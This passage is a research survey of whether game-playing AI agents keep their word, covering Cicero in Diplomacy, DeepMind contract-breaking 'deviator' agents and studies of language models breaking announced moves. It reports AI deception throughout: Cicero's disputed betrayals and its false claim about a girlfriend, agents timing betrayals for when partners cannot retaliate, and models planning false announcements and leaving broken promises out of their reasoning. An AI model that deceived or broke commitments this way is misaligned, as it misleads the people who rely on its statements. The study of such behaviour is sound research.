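Cicero's earlier conversations also had only a slight influence on its final orders. The planner gave a small bonus to moves that a person would be likely to make after the same conversations. With the weight the team chose, Cicero would pick a move that a person was ten times less likely to make than another if it raised Cicero's expected score by more than about 0.007, on a scale where an average player scores 0.143. The bonus in effect discouraged Cicero from breaking its word, but a modest gain could outweigh it.

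### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its opponents did not know they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

These results don't show that honesty helped Cicero win. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three could write freely, could send only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The most successful of these conditions gained them only 0.2 supply centres on average, which could easily be chance. Playing France rather than Russia made a difference of 2.8 centres.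 Cicero seems to have won mainly through better tactics.

Breaking agreements also had few consequences in the league. *On the Diplomacy AI* points out that players in one-off games can ignore their reputations. Cicero could drop a plan it had described to another player without that player remembering this in the next game.

### Whether Cicero lied or changed its plans

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, said that Meta had designed it to "never intentionally backstab", since all its messages matched what it was planning at the time. He added that "sometimes it changes its mind", in a statement that *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes. The team likewise wrote in a public question session, posting as MetaAI_Official, that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed but did not intentionally lie.

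Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". They hold that an honest commitment must be honest when made and upheld afterward, and they found that Cicero failed on both counts.

Cicero clearly did not always keep its commitments. As France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. A player in a stag hunt who defects because he doubts his partner could give the same reason. But Cicero's planner could not explain its choices through the language model, so the reply may only be the sort of thing people write after an attack.

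Park and colleagues' evidence that Cicero was insincere comes mainly from one episode. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero made its offer to England after agreeing on the attack with Germany.

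That order of events is suspicious, but it doesn't settle the question. Cicero planned again after every message, so it could have planned to attack England, then to defend it, then to attack it again, and described its plan accurately each time. We can't rule this out because the transcript contains the messages but not the plans. The message to England could also have been one of the contradictions that the filter missed. Or it may not have reported a plan at all, since Cicero's plans were lists of orders, which can't include conditions like "if anyone invades". Nothing in the design tied a conditional promise to what Cicero would do if the condition came true.

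Park and colleagues go further and say that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance. This is hard to reconcile with how Cicero worked, because its planner chose moves and Cicero then wrote messages to fit them. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships with other players over the course of a game.

But Park and colleagues can call Cicero deceptive without proving that it had a plan of this kind. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others for some purpose other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. A sincere player can fit this definition if it often changes plans and lets others keep relying on the old ones. Cicero had no rule requiring it to warn players when it dropped a plan it had shared with them. Its filter against giving too much away would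 have tended to block such a warning, since telling England about the attack would have helped England defend itself.

The clearest falsehood in the transcripts was about Cicero's personal life, not its plans. After a fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest about its moves, but the only safeguard for claims about its personal life was a list of about a hundred blocked words and phrases.

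### Comparing messages with moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues also organised 24 games between people and Cicero, with two to four people in each. They told the people that an AI was playing. Cicero won 20 of the games.

The researchers measured broken commitments with a program that identified which moves a message committed its sender to and compared them with the sender's final orders. The human players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received they thought were lies. The percentages below are shares of all messages sent from one kind of player to the other.

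| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments | Sender marked as a lie | Receiver took for a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 0.8% | – | 14.4% |
| A person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 5.3% | – |
| A person to another person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 7.1% |

By this measure Cicero kept its word somewhat better than people did. But about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were false alarms, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. It checked only specific moves, so it could not detect a broken alliance. It also looked back no further than the previous message, so it would have missed some of the betrayals that Park and colleagues describe.

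The count also doesn't measure whether Cicero was sincere. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that a player may break a commitment because a plan changed, but they still count this as deception if the player didn't tell the other side. Meta's claim was about whether Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them. Testing that would require comparing each message with Cicero's plan at the time, rather than with its final orders.

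Human players took Cicero's messages for lies twice as often as they did one another's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than they did. They were poor judges of honesty, spotting only 5 of the 45 lies that other people told them, and they had no way to check Cicero's plans.

Cicero's messages also had little influence. When it suggested a move to a person who had been planning something else, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from another person. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, who worked on the study, called what Cicero writes during a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. His description is hard to reconcile with how few commitments Cicero broke, unless most of its messages didn't commit it to anything specific.

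### Contracts that agents could keep or break

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) started with agents that had learned to play without communicating. They tested two ways for the agents to agree on contracts without using natural language. A contract limits what each of two players may do on the next turn.

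In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract agents can propose is peace. Under this contract, neither side may move into a province the other occupies or a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it. An agent decides whether to propose it by simulating the next turn with and without peace and comparing its chances of winning.

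In the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every order both sides will give. Each agent can propose one contract to each of the others, then chooses a single contract from those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one. To find offers the other side might accept, the agents work out how much each side would gain over what it would expect without a deal, multiply the two gains, and look for the contract with the largest product. In Susan and Roberto's dilemma, where both get 6 without a deal, this method would pick high effort for both. Each then gains 1, whereas any deal in which only one of them works hard leaves that person worse off than with no deal.

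When agents always kept their contracts, those that could make exact contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't communicate. Those that could make peace contracts won up to 56% more often.

The team then added agents that could break contracts. Simple Deviators agree to a contract and then choose their moves as if they hadn't. Conditional Deviators assume the other side will keep the contract and look for the best response to the moves it requires, even if that response breaks the contract. Laura reasons this way once she has Claudia's goods. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

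Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Binary Negotiators stop making deals with any agent that has broken a contract with them, for the rest of the game. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the offender lose. Instead of maximising their own chance of winning, they maximise

*V*(own) − *V*(offender),

where *V* is a player's estimated chance of winning. A Sanctioning Agent will therefore give up one percentage point of its own chances if this costs the offender more than one. Neither kind of defender breaks its own contracts.

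Refusing to deal with offenders greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, and sometimes removed it. Punishing offenders worked better, and when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the agents that punished them.

People lied to Cicero more than twice as often, per message, as they lied to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people did this because they thought Cicero didn't hold grudges.

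### Why learned deviators kept nearly every contract

Conditional Deviators break a contract for even a slight gain, so they often provoke punishment early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The team searched for the pair of thresholds with which the agent won most often against six Sanctioning Agents, and played over 40,000 games with each pair they tried.

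The best Learned Deviators honoured 99.8% of their peace contracts and 99.7% of their exact contracts. In games where a Learned Deviator broke a peace contract, the first breach came on turn 82 on average, and the games lasted 101 turns on average. For exact contracts, the averages were turn 93 and 110 turns. An early breach brings a small gain and a long period of punishment from opponents who are still strong, while the gain from a late breach may decide who wins. A late breach also leaves little time for retaliation, as with Gauthier's farmer, who is about to retire to Florida.

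Learned Deviators gained only slightly from waiting, winning 1.7% more often than Sanctioning Agents under peace contracts and 1.0% more often under exact contracts. They won just over half of the games in which they broke a contract, but partly because they tended to break contracts when their opponents were already weak.

A partner who relied on the 99.7% figure would almost always be right, but could be badly wrong on the turn that mattered most, because the rare breaches came when the agent had most to gain and the partner was least able to respond. The stag hunt's 7/8 threshold applies to the turn when the hunter has to choose, so even a nearly perfect record doesn't guarantee that trust is justified on that turn.

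The agents kept their contracts because the others punished breaches, and they had no separate preference for keeping their word. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that cooperation could gradually erode if Sanctioning Agents also learned to break contracts, or stopped punishing others because punishing hurt their own results. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not at one, because an agent can gain a little by behaving differently. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, could make cooperation more stable.

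### Language models that play without special training

Cicero and DeepMind's agents relied on planners trained for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) instead described the board in text so that general-purpose language models could play the full game, including free-form negotiation. They counted how often each of four models broke its promises over eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against France's orders for the same turn.

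The models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure, 56.6%, for newer models that announced moves in much simpler games. These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.8%, because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, many of which contained no promise, while Duffy and colleagues divided by promises.

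How often a model kept its word depended heavily on what it had promised:

| Model | Not to interfere | Defence and non-aggression | Joint attack | Support for another's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% broken | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models made promises they could easily keep and broke those that would have limited their freedom most. Lack of skill could produce a similar pattern. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by leaving its units where they are, which Mistral Small did with 59% of its orders before the researchers improved its instructions. To keep a promise of support, it has to write a correct support order, and the models often got these wrong. A failure to act is counted as a broken promise, so the total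 may include cases where a model tried to help an ally and failed.

The count is also rough. When Duffy and colleagues ran three judges on 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Another of their comparisons suggests that agreements did restrain at least one model. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when neither could negotiate, but the two scored about the same when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. They made this comparison with only one pair of models, and o3 may have gained less from negotiation for other reasons.

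Each model also kept a private diary of its strategy. Duffy and colleagues compared promises only with orders, so their figures combine lies, changes of plan and mistakes. Comparing each promise with diary entries from around the same time could help separate these, if the diary reflects what the model intended to do.

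## Tests of whether language models do what they announce

Lies, changes of plan and mistakes are easier to tell apart in games much simpler than Diplomacy. When a game has only two or six choices, researchers can ask a model for its plan, its announcement and its move, then compare the three.

### Announcements the models did not write

The 56.6% rate of broken promises that Shi and colleagues reported in April 2026 comes from six such games, each played once by three to five agents. Two of them, the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, are group versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the Weakest Link, which resembles a stag hunt, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. In the other three, the best move depends on how many others make it: someone has to volunteer, a bar is fun only if fewer than half go, and a lake's fish stock collapses if the group catches too many.

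The researchers tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. Newer models may behave differently. Each prompt gave the rules, told the model to maximise its payout, and listed what it and the other agents had "announced". For example, a model might read that it had announced a catch of 2 fish and that two others had each announced 4. It then chose its actual catch. Each model answered every prompt five times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

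Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models, going through all the possibilities so that every model faced the same temptations. Because the announcements didn't come from the models' own plans, the experiment can't show whether a model speaks sincerely. It comes closer to testing promise-keeping, since it measures whether a model acts on words that the prompt attributes to it.

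The typical model contradicted its announcements 56.6% of the time, somewhat less often than a model that ignored them would. Each model faced every possible announcement of its own equally often, so a model that ignored them would contradict them half the time in the three games with two choices and five times in six in the three games with six choices, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini averaged exactly 66.7% in groups of every size.

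| Model | All six games | Public Goods | Weakest Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% broken | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 37% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 83% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 50% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 29% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| *A model that ignores its announcement* | 67% | 83% | 83% |

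Public Goods is the better test of promise-keeping, because players always lose tokens by keeping a promise to contribute. Each player has 5 tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. In a group of five, a player gets back 0.3 of a token for each token they put in. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B always gave less than they had announced, unless they had announced zero. Qwen3-30B always gave exactly what it had announced. Its contributions rose and fell with the announcements it had been assigned, so generosity alone can't explain them. However, it was also the least consistent model. On average, only 69% of its five answers to a prompt agreed.

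In the Weakest Link, a player does best to match the lowest effort among the others, so breaking the announcement was usually sensible. In 30 of the 36 situations, the announcement assigned to the model differed from the lowest effort that the others had announced. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash departed from their announcement in all 30 and kept it in the 6 where the two matched. In half of the 30 they did more than they had announced, and in the other half they did less, after another player had announced a lower effort than theirs. These models kept their announcements when the others' announcements gave them a reason to, as theory predicts for a self-committing message.

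### Breaking a promise without mentioning it

Shi and colleagues also collected the reasons that models gave for 20,428 broken announcements and had GPT-5.1 grade them. In 49.6% of cases, the models never mentioned the announcement. In another 4%, they mentioned it without acknowledging that they were departing from it, and in 30% they described the change in neutral terms, such as reconsidering. They used words like "lie" or "break promise", or discussed the announcement as a strategic move, in only 16% of cases. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules" and caught 5 fish after announcing that it would catch none.

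The models differed widely in how often their reasoning left out the announcement. GPT-5-mini's did so in 83% of cases and Qwen3-235B's in 19%. Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking in these tests resembles unreflective pursuit of the payoff more than deliberate deception.

That is a reasonable reading, but what a model leaves out of its reasoning is weak evidence of what it took into account. The prompts asked for brief reasoning, and OpenAI filters the reasoning its models release. A model also has little reason to discuss a promise it never made. The reasoning doesn't always match the recorded choice, either. In one printed example, Qwen3-30B argues for sticking to its announcement of 0 fish, but its recorded catch is 5.

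### Comparing the plan, the announcement and the action

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) let models write their own announcements. Five copies of GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6 played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it meant to do and what it would say. The agents then announced their moves one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements. After seeing all the announcements and its own plan, each agent chose its action. After each round, the agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5, and they saw their own ratings before planning again.

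Comparing the three stages gives four possibilities:

| Announcement matched plan | Action matched announcement | What happened | Shi and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sincere and kept | Fully honest |
| Yes | No | Sincere, then dropped | Impulsive deviation |
| No | Yes | Contrary to the plan, but kept | Intended deceptive |
| No | No | Contrary to the plan, and broken | Premeditated deception |

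Cicero's transcripts couldn't separate the second row from the fourth, because they didn't include its plans.

The labels are a little harsh. An agent in the second row may have had a good reason to change its mind after hearing the others. The last two rows may include some sincere speakers, because an agent that spoke late could have changed its written plan after hearing other announcements and then truthfully announced the new one. A model's written plan may also not reflect its real one.

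The table below gives the percentage of announcements that each model broke when playing with copies of itself. The figures in brackets are the percentage of those broken announcements that already differed from the written plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
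| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |

Overall, the agents broke just under half of their announcements, and about four in five of the broken ones were insincere, because they contradicted what the agent already planned to do. If the models had followed a rule against insincere statements, they would have avoided most of the false announcements, though they might then have announced less cooperative moves.

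The wording of the prompts may have raised the number of lies. Each agent was asked separately what it would do and what it would say, and was later reminded that its real choice was private.

### Sincere announcements that the models dropped

The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In this game, everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. If anyone does, the volunteers get 0 and the others get 1. In 28% of its announcements, GPT-5.2 said what it planned to do and then did something else. Only about 1% contradicted its plan and were also broken. Shi and colleagues single out this case, but their figures contain three others in which most broken announcements had matched the plan: GPT-5.2 in the El Farol Bar, Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma and Llama in the fishing game.

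All four come from games in which the best move depends on how many others make it. An agent may plan to volunteer and say so, then hear someone else offer, which gives it a reason to withdraw. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, a self-interested agent's best move in a given round is the same whatever the others say, so their announcements give it no reason to change its plan. In those two games, at least 92% of the broken announcements contradicted the agent's plan.

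Withdrawing is risky if several agents do it at once. GPT-5.2's agents averaged −0.73 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which means nobody volunteered in between 15% and 26% of rounds. The rate of broken announcements also rose, from 10% in the first round to about a third by the fourth. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to leave the volunteering to others.

### Honest announcements without cooperation

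In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but they get 3 each if all order the cheap one and 2 each if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents announced "cheap" and ordered "expensive" in nearly every round. They rated their trust in one another at 1.2 on average and earned 2.

Claude's agents did the same in the first round, when every announcement was false. Only 6% were false in the second round, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Their trust rose from 1.0 to 2.9, but they still earned 2, because they had started truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish instead of ordering the cheap one. Honest, self-interested players in a prisoner's dilemma should behave this way.

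Llama's agents were as dishonest as GPT-5.2's but earned 2.99. They announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. The benefit to a diner is unclear, but this behavior resembles the equilibrium Demichelis and Weibull describe, in which everyone says "hare" and hunts stag. Counting broken announcements doesn't distinguish these cooperative agents from GPT-5.2's, which never cooperated.

In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude became honest in different ways. Nearly all their announcements were false at first, but by the last round GPT-5.2's agents broke 5% of theirs and Claude's broke 8%. Claude's agents had come to cooperate to some extent. Their payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means they were giving about 2 of their 5 tokens. GPT-5.2's agents had mostly stopped claiming that they would cooperate, and their payoff ended at 5.03, almost exactly what players earn when nobody gives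 anything.

### The Weakest Link as a group stag hunt

The Weakest Link has the same structure as Blume and Ortmann's minimum game. Each of the five agents chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives

3 × (lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort).

Each agent gets 5 if all five choose 5, and nothing if all choose 0. Every level of effort is an equilibrium when all five choose it. An agent that chooses 5 while someone else chooses 0 loses 10. Reducing effort from 5 to 4 saves an agent 2 but loses it 3 if the other four have all chosen 5, so full effort is worthwhile only if there is at least a 2/3 chance that all four have chosen 5. If the four decide independently, each has to have about a 90% chance of choosing 5.

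An agent that plans to make little effort gains nothing by persuading the others to make more, because its own effort sets the reward. Aumann's argument is therefore weaker here than in his own game.

| Model | Announcements broken, first round | Last round | Average payoff, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 72% | 10% | 2.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 11% | 0.62 |

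Claude's agents planned, announced and delivered full effort in all 1,000 cases. GPT-5.2's agents broke fewer announcements than Llama's over the ten rounds but earned much less. In the fourth round, they broke only 1% of their announcements but earned an average of 0.64. No GPT-5.2 agent earned more than 3 in any round, so the lowest effort in a group was never above 3. Agents that announce a low effort and then make it are honest, but their group stays at the poor equilibrium.

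Shi and colleagues ran no version without announcements, so their results can't show how much difference the announcements made. The Claude agents planned to give full effort before anyone had spoken in the first round, so they might have done just as well without them.

Mixed groups give some evidence that announcements mattered:

| Group | Claude's average payoff | GPT-5.2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
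| Five Claude agents | 5.00 | – |
| Four Claude, one GPT-5.2 speaking last | 4.82 | 4.76 |
| Four Claude, one GPT-5.2 speaking first | 3.84 | 3.79 |
| Three Claude, two GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| One Claude speaking first, four GPT-5.2 | 1.53 less 0.08 | 1.53 |
| Five GPT-5.2 agents | – | 0.62 |

A single GPT-5.2 agent did little harm if it spoke after four Claude agents. When it spoke first, everyone lost more than 1 point on average, perhaps because it named a lower effort and the others followed. Groups with two GPT-5.2 agents did almost as badly as groups with five. The loss to the group as a whole was large because one cautious member sets the reward for everybody. Shi and colleagues describe the differences between models in this game as small, which is true of the gap between members of the same group.

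### Whether some models take announcements as binding

The gaps within a group were largest in the Diner's Dilemma. A lone Llama agent that spoke first among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82, while the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. When it spoke last, its averages fell to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude. The losses lasted through all ten rounds.

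Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama behaves as if other agents' announcements were commitments, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish regardless. If so, Llama relies on other agents' announcements even though it often breaks its own.

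An agent that took others at their word would be easy to exploit, but other results from the same experiment don't fit that explanation well. When Llama's agents played one another, nearly all of them announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they can't have believed one another's announcements.

The payoffs also allow a rough check of whether Llama relied on announcements. If the other four always ordered the expensive dish, Llama must have ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. GPT-5.2's announcements in these groups were false 79% of the time and Claude's 14%, so GPT-5.2 must have promised to order the cheap dish more often. An agent that relied on announcements should then have ordered the cheap dish more often with GPT-5.2, but Llama did so less often.

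Two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents did better than their partners, averaging 4.38 against 1.53, but two grouped with three Claude agents still lost heavily. Llama may have been more willing to cooperate in some groups, regardless of what the others announced. Either way, a model that does well with copies of itself can lose badly to other models, and its results in one kind of group don't reliably predict its results in another.

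### Small models with and without messages

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026), copies of four small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played four games in pairs for ten rounds. In half of the sessions, the agents sent no messages. In the rest, each agent sent one sentence before each choice and wrote it before seeing the other's.

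In their stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting stag is the better choice for anyone who thinks the partner is more than 1/3 likely to do the same, so this game is far less risky than Artemis and Calliope's. As in Aumann's game, a hare hunter still gains if the partner wrongly trusts them to hunt stag.

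Messages raised the share of rounds in which both players hunted stag from 56% to 83%. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose from 42% to 72%. Two of the models account for most of this:

| Model | Stag, no messages | Stag, messages | Cooperated in dilemma, no messages | Cooperated in dilemma, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 92% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 57% | 86% | 48% | 76% |
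| Falcon 3 7B | 87% | 86% | 70% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 92% | 72% | 82% |

Without messages, Qwen and Granite mostly alternated between the two moves. Over the four games, 92% of Qwen's agents and 83% of Granite's changed their move every round. They did this even in a game where cooperating is always the better choice for both players, so they were hardly playing strategically. Averaged over all models and games, messages reduced how often agents changed their move between rounds from 64% to 19%.

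Part of the messages' effect may have little to do with their content. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message. An unrelated text beginning "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7 points, but raised it by 8 when presented as coming from the partner. Qwen therefore responded to both the content and its apparent source. For Falcon, the unrelated text lowered the rate about as much as the real message did.

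Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents stuck to the same move from round to round, not whether the move matched the agent's own message. Their results show that talk can make small models steadier and more cooperative, but not that the talk was honest. Cooperation may have risen in the prisoner's dilemma because the agents didn't know how many rounds they would play, which could have made the repeated game work like a stag hunt. But models that alternate between moves for no strategic reason may not be cooperating strategically either.

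### People playing with agents that sometimes break promises

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, found that people cooperated more with an agent that occasionally broke its promises than with one that always kept them. The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people.

The experiment involved 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged four free-form messages with that partner before choosing. The partner was either another student or an agent built on GPT-4, a much older model than the others described here. Prompts gave each agent one of three characters. "Cooperative" agents aimed to help the human partner, "selfish" agents aimed to maximise their own payoff, and "fair" agents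 balanced the two with a slight preference for themselves. The prompts did not instruct any agent to keep or break promises.

| Partner | Kept its promises to cooperate | People's cooperation, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent | Always | Lower |
| Fair agent | Usually | About the same |
| Selfish agent | Seldom | Much lower |

People often agreed to cooperate with every kind of partner. They broke these agreements more often with cooperative agents than with fair ones, though they rated both as more trustworthy than human partners. They defected against the cooperative agents despite trusting them, since defection in a prisoner's dilemma earns more even when the partner is sure to cooperate.

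Wang and colleagues think the fair agents did better because they resembled people who are willing to cooperate but withdraw when others don't. People who played with these agents also gave the highest estimates of how many other participants would cooperate, which suggests that they saw cooperation as normal. Human readers of the fair agents' reasoning attributed the broken promises mainly to a wish to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. The agents may have made some of these promises sincerely, then broken them because they doubted their partners, as Artemis does when she remembers the hare tracks.

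The results don't show that breaking promises makes people more cooperative, because Wang and colleagues didn't vary promise-breaking on its own. The three characters also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned. An agent that kept every promise to partners who kept theirs, and said beforehand that it would defect against anyone it expected to cheat, might have done at least as well as the fair agents without breaking its word.

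## What verification adds and what only binding can do

The people who played with Wang and colleagues' agents could not see what the agents were planning. The agents' developers could have seen much more, because they can store the reasoning a model writes, record its internal activity and rerun the model on the same input. How much this helps a partner depends on what the inspection proves.

An AI might prove that its statement matches its present plan, which makes the statement verified. It might prove that its policy will produce the stated action when the time comes. Its policy is the full rule for choosing an action based on whatever the AI learns, so it covers what the AI would do if it began to doubt its partner. Or the AI might prove that some outside arrangement would block or punish any other action.

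### A plan that the partner can check

Suppose Alice can check Bob's plan when he says "stag". This removes Aumann's objection, because Bob would fail the check if he planned to hunt hare. Bob could still change his mind afterwards, so Alice can rely on him only if he does so after at most one in eight such statements, the same limit as for a player who never lies. But the check works even if Bob is a known liar. It also makes it harder for him to be vague, since Alice can ask to see his plan whatever he says, and a refusal suggests that he plans to hunt hare, just as an honest hunter's silence does.

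In the prisoner's dilemma, verifying intentions achieves nothing, because Roberto does better by slacking even when he is certain that Susan will work hard. In the exchange game, if Laura foresees that she will keep the money, she doesn't plan to pay. Claudia then has no such plan to verify, and even a perfect check like Kavka's brain scanner can't create one.

### A policy that the partner can read

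Alice would learn more by reading Bob's policy. If it has him hunt stag rather than hares no matter what he comes to think of her, she gets 9 by joining him.

Laura would also benefit if she had to fix her policy before Claudia read it and couldn't change it afterwards, even once the goods arrived. If her policy is to pay on delivery, Claudia delivers and both get 3. If it is to keep the money, Claudia sees this and doesn't deliver, so both get 2. So Laura chooses the policy of paying, even if she cares only about her own payoff.

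In the prisoner's dilemma, letting Roberto read Susan's policy secures cooperation only if her policy depends on his. If he reads that she will work hard whatever he does, he slacks and she gets a payoff of 5.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how this could work. Each player hands in a computer program instead of choosing a move. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. Suppose Susan and Roberto both hand in this program:

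*If the other program is identical to this one, work hard. Otherwise, slack.*

The texts match, so Susan and Roberto both work hard and each get 7. If Roberto hands in a different program, Susan's program slacks, and he gets 6 at best. Neither can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. A program can compare two texts without working out what the other program will do, so the condition isn't circular.

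Cheap talk becomes useful again in this setting. Suppose Susan says beforehand that she will hand in the matching program. If Roberto believes her, he does best to hand in the same one. She gains nothing by lying, since his program would slack if hers were different. Her statement about which program she will use is therefore credible, whereas "I will work hard" failed both of Farrell and Rabin's tests.

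The players still need to agree on a program, because two programs that always slack are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if the others set out to punish them. For Susan and Roberto, that minimum is 6. In one such outcome, Roberto always works hard and Susan works hard half the time, at random. She averages 7.5 and he averages 6, and he can't do better by handing in a different program.

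### Programs that differ and programs that stay hidden

Tennenholtz's solution is fragile because it compares the programs' texts. If Roberto's program contains one extra blank space, both programs slack, although they would otherwise behave identically. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a similar criticism by the economists Peters and Szentes that such programs cooperate only with the exact programs in the equilibrium.

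In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that use logic to reason about each other's behaviour and can cooperate without having identical code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The logical system proves only true statements, so no opponent can exploit this program by defecting while it cooperates.

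When two copies meet, each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. By the theorem, if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both copies cooperate. If it had a proof, both would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This reasoning can be carried out within the proof system, so a proof that both cooperate exists. The programs find it and cooperate as long as the maximum proof length is large enough.

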